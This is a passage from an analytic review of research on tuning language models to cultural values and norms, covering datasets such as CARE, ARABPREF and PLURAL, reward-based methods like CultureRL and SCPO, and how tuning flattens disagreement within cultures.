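Guo and colleagues conclude that models that initially understand a culture better benefit more from tuning. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, since it started with the lowest scores and barely improved on Chinese or Japanese questions. But Llama also started low, and its gain of 1.10 points on Chinese questions was the largest in the study. Qwen was the strongest model on those questions and gained only 0.33, perhaps because it had less room to improve.

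The results by category suggest a narrower claim, that preference tuning can make a model apply its existing knowledge more suitably, but a few hundred pairs are a poor way to add new facts. Tuning on CARE lowered Mistral's scores on Chinese cultural entities (3.03 before tuning) and on proverbs and slang (2.43). Qwen's score on Arab entities also fell slightly. Llama's scores on Chinese opinion questions and everyday commonsense each rose by more than 1.6 points, about twice as much as its scores on entities or literacy.

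More pretraining text in the right language made a much bigger difference. The Swallow models are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral that their developers trained further on Japanese text and instructions. The table shows how much this training added to each model's score on CARE's Japanese questions, and how much tuning on CARE added afterwards.

| Model family | Original | Japanese training | Japanese training and CARE |
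|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.63 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 9B | 5.09 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

Continued pretraining on Japanese text added between 1 and 3 points. Guo and colleagues found that CARE added a further 0.2 to 0.4 points, but only 0.1 for Gemma. With both steps, the 8-billion-parameter Llama slightly outscored the original 70-billion-parameter Llama, which got 5.82. A team that can afford only one step would probably do better to choose pretraining, if enough text exists in the language. But pretraining costs far more than a few hundred rated questions, so some teams may be able to afford only the questions.

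Guo and colleagues tuned Llama on the same number of preference pairs each time, either all about the local culture, all about foreign cultures, or half of each. The even mix did best on questions about the local culture, and foreign pairs alone did worst. Changing the mix raised the score from 4.69 to 4.87 on Chinese questions and from 2.98 to 3.50 on Arabic ones. Contrasting examples may help a model learn which customs belong to which place.

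Generic judgments can also help developers use scarce cultural data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses a global reward model to filter and weight the training data for reward models of minority cultures. This improved those models' accuracy on PRISM, though people in that dataset often preferred replies for reasons unrelated to values.

### What a high score on CARE means

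CARE deliberately excludes highly sensitive and controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. A typical opinion question asks whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and a good answer is that many do and many don't. Excluding controversial topics helps explain why its small group of raters agreed so closely, and it makes the scores easier to reproduce. But it also means the experiment can't show whether native ratings would bring a model closer to a community's views on religion, the family or the care-home question.

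Many of the questions also test knowledge that local people don't have. Native speakers said they knew the answers to 71% of the Chinese questions, 74% of the Arabic ones and 63% of the Japanese ones without looking them up. For questions about Japanese cultural entities, the figure was only 17%.

Using GPT-4o as the judge is less of a concern here because its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers, and it had a human reference answer for every question. Judging without a reference answer is harder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, asked models to pick the culturally appropriate answer from four. GPT-4o chose correctly about 74% of the time in Chinese, 77% in Japanese and 68% in Arabic. Models did worst on questions about values, and often relied on surface features such as an explicit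 mention of the culture. A model trained on cultural data could therefore get higher scores from an AI judge by naming customs more often.

### ARABPREF and the differences between Arab countries

CARE treats Arab culture as a single target. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, introduced ARABPREF, a dataset that covers the 22 countries of the Arab League separately. Each pair contrasts a preferred and a discouraged behaviour in one country. For alcohol, the preferred behaviour is to avoid it entirely in Saudi Arabia, to drink only at licensed places in Jordan, and to treat it as normal in most restaurants in Lebanon. The 31,060 training pairs are split evenly between English and Modern Standard Arabic.

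The researchers tuned Llama, Qwen and Jais, a model built for Arabic, and compared ARABPREF with two other cultural datasets, PALM and the Arabic part of CARE. PALM is a collection of Arabic instructions and answers with no preference pairs, so they used it for SFT. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for cultural appropriateness after SFT on PALM and DPO on every other dataset.

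| Model and language | Untuned | PALM | CARE | ARABPREF | ARABPREF and CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 3.23 | 3.74 | 3.85 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Llama, Arabic | 3.13 | 3.36 | 3.24 | 3.49 | 3.76 |
| Qwen, English | 3.41 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.38 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 3.89 | 3.36 | 4.21 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Jais, English | 3.41 | 3.18 | 3.99 | 4.33 | 4.39 |
| Jais, Arabic | 3.40 | 3.26 | 3.36 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

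ARABPREF improved all three models in both languages and beat PALM every time. It clearly beat CARE only with Jais and with Llama in Arabic. This is a modest result, because ARABPREF has about 48 times as many pairs as CARE has Arabic training questions, and the test questions resemble ARABPREF's training data.

The researchers also tested a small sample of ARABPREF on Qwen, with 30 pairs per country (660 in total), close to the size of CARE's Arabic part. The sample scored 4.02 in English and 3.87 in Arabic, compared with 4.28 and 4.21 for CARE, so CARE's native ratings seem more useful per pair. Adding the sample to CARE raised the English score to 4.50 but lowered the Arabic score to 4.01.

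The ARABPREF comparison doesn't include a generic dataset, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the data's cultural content. GPT-4o also rated the answers' general quality (accuracy, depth and relevance). After DPO on ARABPREF, general quality rose slightly more than cultural appropriateness for every model in both languages. For Jais in English, quality rose by 1.01 points and appropriateness by 0.92. Better cultural knowledge may have improved both ratings, or the training may simply have produced fuller answers that GPT-4o rated more highly.

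#### Multiple-choice results

A multiple-choice test is less sensitive to style. ARABPREF includes one with 992 questions in each language, most with four options. One wrong option usually describes the opposite of the correct behaviour, and two describe how people behave in other Arab countries.

Tuning Qwen on ARABPREF raised its accuracy from 63.3% to 67.0% in English, but only from 57.6% to 58.0% in Arabic. With CARE added, it reached 68.6% in English and 58.7% in Arabic. The English gains are probably real, but with 992 questions, a change of a point or less could easily be due to chance. PALM lowered the accuracy of both models tested, by as much as 9 points for Jais in English.

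For Jais in Arabic, which dataset is better depends on the test. Its accuracy rose from 39.4% to 40.2% with ARABPREF and to 45.6% with CARE. In the free-text test, however, ARABPREF raised cultural appropriateness by 0.84, while CARE made almost no difference. The most likely explanation is that ARABPREF taught Jais to write in a way that suited the judge, without teaching it much about how Arab countries differ.

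#### Travel advice as a source of norms

Liang, Orel and colleagues collected norms from travel blogs, etiquette guides and official travel advice, including from embassies, and added entries from an existing cultural database. Gemini 2.5 Flash then turned these into training pairs. Such sources describe what a visitor should avoid, so they are much more useful for questions about dress or greetings than for questions about what a grown child owes a parent. Elder care is one of the dataset's 200 topics, but the family category it belongs to isn't among the ten largest, so that category can supply only about 2% of the pairs.

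The web sources cover only 13 of the 22 countries individually, and the data for the other nine seems to be worse. In the paper, 40 annotators, nearly all of them living in their native countries, checked the test data and rejected 15% of the English test pairs overall. By the paper's counts, they rejected 11% for the 13 countries with their own sources and 24% for the rest. For Somalia, they rejected 112 of 144 pairs.

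The paper describes these checks only for the test data. If the training pairs had the same error rate, about 2,400 of the 15,530 English ones would have failed. The annotators' scores also agreed less with GPT-4o's on cultural appropriateness than on any other criterion. The rank correlation was 0.71 in English and 0.67 in Arabic, compared with 0.83 and 0.78 for general quality.

### Survey answers against ordinary ratings

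Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, came closer to testing values. They started from surveys of 100 people in each of 20 countries and kept only questions about how people should behave or what goals are worth pursuing. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the person's views and one that doesn't. In one example, a worker at a dangerous factory asks whether to join an unofficial strike, and the preferred reply advises against it. The dataset has about 500,000 triplets, each made up of a dilemma and its two replies.

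The main comparison was with Community Alignment, the preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta. For India, Agarwal and colleagues used only its ratings by Indians, on prompts the raters had written themselves about things that mattered to them. Because both datasets were Indian, the comparison tested whether pairs that isolate values work better than ordinary ratings by local people. Community Alignment had three times as many training pairs for India and nearly twice as many for Brazil.

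The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B for five countries and tested it on 900 dilemmas, such as whether a company should give bonuses by merit or equally. An AI judge scored the replies on nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a study of managers in 62 societies. Tuning on PLURAL brought the model closer to all five countries, reducing the average error by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). Tuning on Community Alignment helped moderately for India but not for Brazil, and naming the country in the prompt had little effect. Pairs based on real survey answers also worked better than pairs based on invented personas. With 5,000 Indian pairs of each kind, PLURAL cut the error by 18% and the persona pairs cut it by 7%.

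People then compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them. When asked which answer was more typical of their country's values, Indian evaluators chose the PLURAL model's over the untuned model's with an estimated probability of 72%, and over the Community Alignment model's with a probability of 62%. For Brazilian evaluators, the probabilities were 58% and 52%, neither reliably different from 50%. Japanese evaluators compared the PLURAL model only with the untuned one, and chose it 71% of the time.

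This is the best human evidence in any of these experiments, but it has limits. The 36 dilemmas were those on which the models' automated scores differed most, and the Indian evaluators were mostly men under 30. Evaluators also judged what is typical rather than what they would want. One Japanese evaluator said that society values harmony but that they cared more about individual expression. Another evaluator called an answer "quintessentially Indian" because it suggested a WhatsApp group for a family reunion, which is a local detail rather than a value.

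Much of the improvement may not be specific to each country either. The tuned models differed from one another by an average of 0.089 points on the GLOBE scales, only about 18% of the 0.494-point average difference between the countries themselves. The error for India fell from 1.304 to 0.943, so the Indian model must have moved at least 0.361 points from the untuned one. Since it ended up only about 0.09 points from the others, most of that movement was probably in a direction all five models shared.

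A shared shift could still be an improvement, for instance if the untuned model was far from all five countries in the same way. But one generic dataset could make that correction for everybody. A simple check would be to ask Indians to choose between the Indian model and the Brazilian one.

#### Harmful answers

In an older experiment, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared local and generic data for safety. Native speakers of eight languages wrote harmful prompts and labelled them as global or local. A local example from the Philippines asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group, shouldn't receive an education. Most people would see that the question is hostile, but a model needs some local knowledge to recognise the history behind it.

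The researchers then tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs built from these prompts. Training only on local harms reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, 11.6 percentage points more than training on global harms did. Training on global harms also reduced local harms, but by less. GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, and the model is now old. Even so, the result is evidence that training on local safety data need not reduce general safety.

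### Large models without cultural tuning

The small models in these studies improved, but they rarely caught up with large general ones. On CARE, GPT-4o scored 8.73 on Chinese questions, 8.05 on Arabic ones and 8.27 on Japanese ones, and DeepSeek-V3 did about as well. After DPO on CARE, the best small models scored 7.61, 5.85 and 6.61 respectively, and the one tested on Japanese also had the extra pretraining. GPT-4o was also the judge and might have favoured its own answers, but that can't explain DeepSeek's scores. The tuned Qwen did beat two larger models on Chinese questions, Gemma with 27 billion parameters and Llama with 70 billion.

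On ARABPREF's multiple-choice questions, all four large models beat every tuned small one, with accuracy of 74.8% to 80.5% in English and 71.6% to 76.5% in Arabic. Before tuning, Qwen 7B trailed the best large model by 17.2 points in English and 18.9 in Arabic. Tuning it on ARABPREF and CARE closed about 31% of the English gap and about 6% of the Arabic gap. An untuned Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters did better than the tuned Qwen 7B, reaching 73.9% in English and 71.4% in Arabic.

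These results suggest that a community that mainly wants accurate answers about its customs should use the strongest general model it can afford, and tell that model which country the user lives in, before it considers tuning a small model. The large models in these studies are no longer the best available, so the gap between large general models and small tuned ones has probably grown. Tuning a small model makes more sense for a community that needs to run the model on its own computers because of cost, privacy or a poor internet connection.

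These results don't show that large models already share a community's values. GPT-4o did well on CARE's Arabic questions, but its default answers were very far from Jordan's on Tao and colleagues' map. CARE and ARABPREF mostly test knowledge of customs, which gives large models an advantage because they were trained on more text.

The results also don't show that cultural data is useless for large models, which would require tuning a large model on it and comparing the result with the same model untuned or tuned on generic data. The largest model that Agarwal and colleagues tuned had 14 billion parameters, and its error for Brazil fell by only 6.0%. For a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the error fell by 6.7%, so size made little difference over that range. Both gains were far smaller than Llama's, but the researchers hadn't adjusted the training settings for the new models.

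The closest thing to a test on a large model is *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used SFT on World Values Survey answers instead of preference pairs and evaluated the models on tasks such as detecting hate speech. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama's average score on the Arabic tasks from 31 to 43, but a prompt alone raised it to 56. With a 70-billion-parameter model, training lowered the Arabic average from 65.1 to 63.3 but raised the Bengali average from 33.0 to 37.2. A plausible explanation is that the larger model had little to learn about Arabic and more to learn about Bengali. However, detecting hate speech is very different from giving advice, so these results provide little evidence about values.

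A larger model may also be easier to tune. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), targeted training worked on Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, but failed on Qwen 3 with 4 billion. However, Qwen also had fewer training pairs and had already been through stronger preference tuning, and either difference could explain the failure. When the researchers tried to move Qwen towards Chinese personas, the American personas improved most.

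## Other ways to train in a culture's values

Besides using preference pairs, developers have tried to train models in a culture's values by labelling the cultural content of ordinary training data, by tuning on survey answers, stories or simulated conversations, and by rewarding answers that fit local norms. Most of these methods raised scores on the tests their developers chose, but the gains often depended on the base model or on how the test was run. Several of the tests also drew on the same survey as the training.

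### How much culture the training data contains

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured how often the data at each stage of training touches on culture. They used Cohere's Command-A model to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets. They defined cultural content broadly, including facts about customs, social attitudes, etiquette and stereotypes, and even a mention of rupees or a request to translate a passage from Russian to Korean. The table shows one dataset for each stage.

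| Dataset | Stage | Share labelled cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |

The cultural share of the data rises between SFT and preference tuning, rather than narrowing at every step like a funnel. Mathematics explains most of the rise, because maths problems rarely mention a culture and make up 42% of the Dolci samples but only 4% of those from UltraFeedback. OpenThoughts is 89% mathematics. Within seven of the 11 subject areas, including law and social science, UltraFeedback has a smaller cultural share than Dolci.

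The shift towards maths, code and science explains only a little over half of the fall in cultural content after pretraining, from 65% to 12%. If every subject in Dolci had the same cultural share as in CulturaX, about 35% of Dolci would be cultural. The rest of the fall comes from less cultural content within each subject.

Part of that remainder is probably an artefact. Command-A read whole web pages from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the later datasets, and longer texts are more likely to mention a place or a custom. People also disagreed about what counts as cultural. Three native speakers labelled the same prompts in each of seven languages or scripts, and their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That much disagreement could explain the gap between 12% and 18%, but hardly the gap between 65% and 1%.

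It's also unclear how much a low share matters. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much cultural data a model needs, or how much it forgets after pretraining. A maths dataset that never mentions families may not change what the model learned about them.

Adding more languages increased the number of places the data covered, but beyond a point it didn't increase the share of it that was cultural. Coverage within a language was also uneven. In Portuguese, for example, 74% of the located cultural samples concerned Brazil and 11% concerned Portugal. The cultural share was far higher in datasets that people from many countries wrote themselves, at 68% in the Aya Dataset, a multilingual collection of instructions, and 50% in PRISM.

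### Filtering the data or labelling it

A developer could pick out any cultural samples in a generic dataset and train on those. Sahu and colleagues tried this with Tiny Aya, a multilingual chat model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated part of Dolci into 66 other languages, kept the 15% of samples with a cultural label, and tuned the finished model on those. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points to 71.0% on NormAd, a test in which the model decides whether someone's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country. Accuracy on a maths test fell by 5 points to 55.1%.

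Their second experiment kept the whole dataset and added the labels to it. The method works as follows:

1. Command-A labels each prompt with its subject, its task, the kind of culture involved and the place, and a separate program adds the language. For a request to write a formal email to a boss in Korea, the labels include "writing", "culture as dynamics" (how people behave in a given situation) and "Korea".
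2. The developers put these labels at the end of the prompt and again at the start of the example answer.
3. They remove all the labels from the prompt in half of the samples. They also drop about half of the labels at random from individual samples.
4. The model trains on the result. Since labels still appear at the start of the answer, it has to learn to work out the missing ones from the question itself.

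Given the care-home question, such a model would ideally identify it as a question about family behaviour in India and answer accordingly. Sahu and colleagues trained the base version of Tiny Aya on the data with and without labels. The labels raised accuracy on NormAd from 65.4% to 73.4% and on a test of social stereotypes by 6 points, with no loss in maths. Accuracy on a test of everyday cultural knowledge fell by 1 point.

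These headline results, in which labelling looks far better than filtering, both come from one way of running NormAd, with prompts in several languages and no reasoning before the answer. The paper's appendix gives results for three others. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, for each.

| How the model took NormAd | Tuning on cultural samples | Adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Several languages, direct answer | +0.2 | +8.0 |
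| Several languages, reasoning first | +0.4 | −3.9 |
| English, direct answer | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| English, reasoning first | +1.2 | −3.7 |

Averaged over the four settings, filtering gained 1.3 points and labelling 0.8. The two experiments started from different models and each figure comes from a single run, so this doesn't show that filtering is better, but it leaves little reason to think labelling is better for norms. Labelling's clearer advantage is that it didn't damage the model's maths. Its losses when the model reasoned first are a concern, because many current models reason before answering by default.

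### Survey answers, stories and conversations

Neither experiment provides much evidence about values, since NormAd is mostly about manners. Survey answers are the obvious source of data on values and come from real people, but they are a poor guide to people's priorities in concrete situations.

Adilazuarda and colleagues tested whether descriptions and stories could fill this gap. For each of ten cultures, they trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model. They trained the adapters on WVS answers, Wikipedia articles about the culture, NormAd's etiquette stories, or a combination. They then scored the adapted models out of 100 on recognising offensive language, with penalties for missed cases and false alarms.

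For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, survey answers alone gave a score of 29.6, about the same as the untuned model's 30.0. Adding the stories raised it to 40.9. But the stories made almost no difference to the other two models. Gemma's score went from 39.2 to 40.0, and Qwen's from 48.1 to 47.7.

Because survey data alone tended to blur the differences between cultures, the researchers also checked whether each adapter suited its own culture best. On each culture's test, they divided the matching adapter's score by the best score among all ten adapters, then averaged the ratios. For Llama, the average rose from 0.76 with surveys alone to 0.89 with stories added, but fell back to 0.76 with both stories and Wikipedia added.

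This measure would give a perfect 1.0 even if all ten adapters were identical, because each would tie for the best score on every test. Qwen's 0.92 with survey data could therefore mean that its adapters were well specialised or that they were nearly the same. For Llama, the researchers' rankings of the adapters are better evidence, because with the stories added, the matching adapter tended to rank higher on its own culture's test.

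Gemma scored much lower on a general knowledge test after training on stories alone (8.1) than after training on survey answers (45.3) or on both (55.2). The test is multiple-choice, so even random guessing should score higher than 8.1. Most likely, training on stories led Gemma to stop answering in the required format, and training on the survey questions, which are also multiple-choice, prevented this.

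#### Simulated social life

People learn many of their values by watching and talking to others. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) describes an attempt to imitate this process. GPT-4 adapted social scenes to five countries, for example by changing a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model then played the characters, each with a private goal. After GPT-4 screened out bad conversations, a model wrote down the intention behind each turn and any cultural expectation it reflected. The researchers then trained smaller models on both the conversations and the intentions.

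To test the training, the researchers gave each model the age, sex and other details of 1,000 WVS respondents per country and had it answer 44 questions as those people would. They measured how far the distribution of the model's answers diverged from that of the real answers, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average divergence from 0.601 to 0.511.

The paper has unusually good controls. Training the same Llama model on conversations about maths problems also reduced the divergence, to 0.582, so about a fifth of the gain didn't require any social content. Training on the simulated conversations alone reduced it to 0.570. Training on the intentions alone didn't reduce it (0.604), yet adding them to the conversations produced most of the final improvement, possibly because an explanation of why someone declined a gift helps a model only if it is also learning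 how such conversations go.

The choice of base model mattered more than the training. Qwen 2.5 7B got slightly worse with training, from 0.482 to 0.488, but it still matched people's answers better than the tuned Llama did.

The test is also partly circular, because the instructions for the role-playing models described each culture using Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on WVS data. The conversations may therefore have passed on a summary of the survey later used as the test. No members of the five cultures supplied any of the dialogue. Yao and colleagues object to this kind of synthetic data because it records a model's picture of a community, possibly including stereotypes, instead of its members' own judgments.

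### Rewarding answers that fit a norm

All the methods so far give a model text to imitate. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a form of reinforcement learning that needs no example answers. The model writes its own answers and receives a reward when they fit a country's norms.

Zhao and colleagues selected 62 WVS questions on which the most common answer differs between countries, and turned each country's most common answer into a statement of a norm. One statement for Iraq is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. They sorted the questions into eight groups by theme, such as religion and gender roles. In each training step, the model writes several answers to a question, and the training program finds the group of norms closest to that question. GPT-4o-mini then scores each answer +1 if it supports at least one of the country's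 norms in the group, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is evasive or unrelated. The program then makes the model more likely to give answers that score above the average for that question.

The researchers applied this to Qwen 2.5 3B for nine countries, with 500 questions per country. They scored how closely the model's answers to the WVS matched the spread of people's answers, where 100 is a perfect match. The average score across the nine countries, each with a separate model, was 72.5 without tuning, 75.9 after SFT and 79.5 after reinforcement learning. The largest gain was for Iraq, from 70.8 to 86.4.

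One of their examples closely resembles the care-home case. A user asks whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay if a relative goes into a home for the elderly. The Iraqi model trained with SFT called this a complex question and listed considerations. The one trained with rewards answered that yes, it would itself be responsible, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. In this example, training with rewards carried over from survey questions to a longer answer, and SFT didn't. But the model answered as though it were an Iraqi with a family of its own, and it's far from clear that a user who has broken with their relatives would find this helpful.

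The scoring explains why that answer is so firm. If the woman in the care-home example were Iraqi, a reply that told her to keep her father at home would earn +1. A reply that fairly set out both options would probably earn 0 for taking no side, or −1 if GPT-4o-mini classified the argument for a care home as a contradiction.

The evidence for the method has two weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 81% of a sample of 101 answers. Zhao and colleagues regard this as strong agreement, but it means that roughly one reward in five was wrong. The norms and the main test also come from the same survey. To compare longer answers, the researchers gave GPT-4o each country's full set of WVS norms and asked which answer was better. It usually preferred CultureRL, but a model trained on those norms had an advantage. In a test of recognising offensive and hateful language, which doesn't use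 the survey, separate models averaged 42.7 after SFT and 48.3 after reinforcement learning. This is better evidence that the method taught them something useful, though not necessarily about values.

### Reward models for one country

A developer can also derive rewards from people's ratings of actual answers. But most of a country's ratings reflect preferences that everyone shares, such as preferring accurate answers, and some of the rest are mistakes. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization* (SCPO) trains a separate reward model for each country and uses a global reward model to separate the country's particular preferences from shared ones and mistakes. It balances a country's preferences against global ones, but not those of groups within the country against each other.

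SCPO first discards the pairs on which the global model agrees with the country's raters, because they teach the new model nothing distinctive. It then weights the remaining pairs. In the basic version, if the global model gives the raters' preferred answer a probability p of winning, the weight is

w = p / (1 − p), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose Indian raters prefer that the father stay with his family. If the global model gives that answer a 40% chance of winning, the pair gets a weight of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. At a 10% chance, the weight falls to 0.11. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* justifies this on the grounds that a strong disagreement is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. That may be true of many pairs in PRISM, the source of the training data, but the method can't distinguish an error from a deep cultural difference. As a result, a community's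 judgments have the least influence where they differ most from the global model's.

The researchers trained reward models for seven countries on English-language PRISM ratings and measured how often each model picked the answer that people from that country had preferred. Compared with ordinary training on all of a country's ratings, SCPO improved this rate most for Mexico, from 60.9% to 67.7%. The average over the seven countries rose only from 62.1% to 62.7%, or to 63.4% with better settings. With Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model, SCPO lowered the average from 62.9% to 61.4%, or to 61.8% with better settings.

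Discarding pairs without weighting the rest lowered average accuracy to 46.9%, worse than guessing, because a model trained only on disagreements learns to oppose the global model even where everyone agrees. A separate test used only the pairs where a country's raters had disagreed with the global model. Ordinary country tuning got 27.4% of these right, basic SCPO 40.6%, and SCPO with the better settings 28.7%. So the version with the best overall accuracy was hardly better than ordinary tuning at predicting a country's distinctive preferences. Its small advantage in overall accuracy must come mostly from predicting shared preferences more accurately.

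### One model for all cultures or one for each

SCPO requires a reward model for every country, and a separate chatbot for each would take more resources. The alternative is to train one model on data from all the cultures and name the relevant culture in the prompt, which is a form of steerable pluralism.

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) gives an early comparison. Its method, CultureSPA, uses almost no outside data. Llama 3 8B wrote about 13,000 questions in the style of the WVS. It answered each one without cultural instruction, and then again as a person from each of 18 countries. Xu and colleagues kept the answers that changed when they named a country, and tuned the model on them. They assumed that an answer is more likely to reflect the model's own bias if it stays the same whatever the country. Their results support this,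 since tuning on the unchanged answers made the match worse for African and Asian countries.

The gains from training were small. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with a country's most common answers, the untuned model averaged 66.2, the 18 separate models averaged 66.8 and the one joint model averaged 67.3. The untuned model reached 67.5 with a more elaborate prompt that told it to consider how the country relates to other cultures.

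Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison for nine countries, using both SFT and reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over countries. Lower is better for the distance from Hofstede's country scores, and higher is better for everything else.

| Test and training method | Separate models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| WVS, CultureSPA | 66.8 | 67.3 |
| WVS, SFT | 75.9 | 79.5 |
| WVS, CultureRL | 79.5 | 82.8 |
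| Distance from Hofstede's scores, SFT | 163.5 | 135.0 |
| Distance from Hofstede's scores, CultureRL | 120.0 | 117.7 |
| Offensive language, SFT | 42.7 | 42.1 |
| Offensive language, CultureRL | 48.3 | 48.2 |

The joint model did better than the separate models on both surveys and performed similarly at recognising offensive language. On the WVS, joint SFT scored higher than separate SFT for all nine countries, and joint CultureRL scored higher than separate CultureRL for eight. The exception was Iraq, where the separate model scored 86.4 and the joint one 83.8.

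Xu and colleagues suggest that a model learns more about each culture from how that culture relates to others. This fits the CARE experiments, where an even mix of local and foreign pairs did best on local questions. But Zhao and colleagues' joint model also trained on far more data, with 4,500 questions compared with 500 for each separate model. Much of what a model needs for these tests, such as how to answer a survey question in the right format, is the same for every country, and the joint model had nine times as many examples to learn it from.

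Results with less data are mixed. When Xu and colleagues used only 20% of their training data, the separate models scored 66.2 and the joint model 65.5. With 40% or more, the joint model scored higher every time, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. A fairer test would give each separate model as many examples as the joint model gets in total, all from its own culture. If the joint model still scored higher, the likely reason would be the contrast between cultures.

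For now, a developer with a few hundred examples per culture should probably start with a joint model, which is also cheaper to maintain. Its political drawback, which none of these scores measure, is that the communities sharing it must decide together how to train it. In the tree of models that Leibo and colleagues propose, a community can change its own copy without asking the others.

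## What tuning does to disagreement within a culture

Members of a community will disagree about questions like the care-home one, whether or not they share a model with other communities. Tuning can make a model's answers more uniform than those of the people it is meant to represent, a loss of variation known as flattening. Culture-specific tuning causes flattening, but part of the loss is harmless, because a model that guesses people's answers well should vary less than they do. Generic tuning seems to cause more of the harmful loss. Training on the full spread of a community's answers can restore much of the variation, though so far mainly on survey questions.

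### Alignment up, diversity down

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested six chat models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 31 World Values Survey questions about topics such as trust, religion and elections. For 80 survey respondents from each of 14 countries, they told the model to answer as someone of each respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on answers to the same questions from 20 other people per country. A second version of the training left out Americans and Australians.

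Their scores rest on a measure of similarity called Soft Accuracy. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to a question with n ordered options, it is

SA = 1 − |y₁ − y₂| / (n − 1)

Soft Accuracy (SA) measures how close two answers are. On a four-point question, neighbouring answers score 0.67 and answers at opposite ends score 0. If the options have no order, identical answers score 1 and different ones score 0. The alignment score is the average SA between the model's answer for a persona and the real respondent's answer. The diversity score is the average of 1 − SA between the model's answers for two personas from different countries. Both scores are out of 100.

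The table shows alignment and diversity before and after tuning on all 14 countries. Alignment rose for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity fell from above 17 to below 11 for every model, compared with 37.9 among the respondents.

| Model | Diversity score | Answers matching people's most common one | Different answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% | 2.5 → 1.1 |
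| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% | 2.6 → 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| People | 37.9 | 50% | 3.6 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret a diversity score below 10 as a probability of over 90% that a tuned model gives identical answers for people from different countries. That doesn't follow for questions with ordered answers, since a score of 10 on a four-point scale could mean that 30% of pairs of answers differ by one step. Still, the last column leaves little doubt that the answers lost most of their diversity.

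Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuned models anchor to the majority's answer, but their figures only partly support this. Gemma settled on almost one answer per question, and that answer was the most common one among people less than half the time. Asked about people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said they trusted them somewhat, yet nearly all the tuned models always answered "Do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues see this as a cautious choice that stays close to most people's views. But when more than half of a group gives one answer, repeating it always earns the highest average Soft Accuracy, so the models had simply learned the wrong answer.

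### Why the score rewards uniform answers

A model can raise its alignment score by ignoring disagreement. Suppose a group splits 50/30/20 over three answers. A model that always gives the most common answer matches a randomly chosen member 50% of the time. A model that answers in the group's own proportions represents the group perfectly but matches only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). The gap is smaller with partial credit. If the three answers form a scale in that order, average Soft Accuracy is 65% for always giving the most common answer and 59% for answering in proportion.

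Some developers remove the disagreement before training starts. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, divided 2,012 WVS respondents in Singapore into 98 overlapping subgroups by age, sex, ethnicity and religion. They trained small models to give each subgroup's most common answer, so the training data contained nothing about the members who disagreed with it. All the subgroups shared the same top answer on only 49 of 214 questions, so keeping them apart matters. Training raised accuracy on combinations the models hadn't seen, such as a particular age and religion, by an average of 17.4%. But it also widened the differences between subgroups in how far the models' answers were from the subgroup's top answer.

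*Aligned but Flattened* uses SFT on individual answers, which in principle shouldn't have this problem. SFT penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's answer. For the 50/30/20 group, the average penalty is 1.03 for a model that assigns those exact probabilities and 2.31 for one that assigns 98% to the top answer and 1% to each of the others. The training therefore favours the true proportions, even though the alignment score doesn't.

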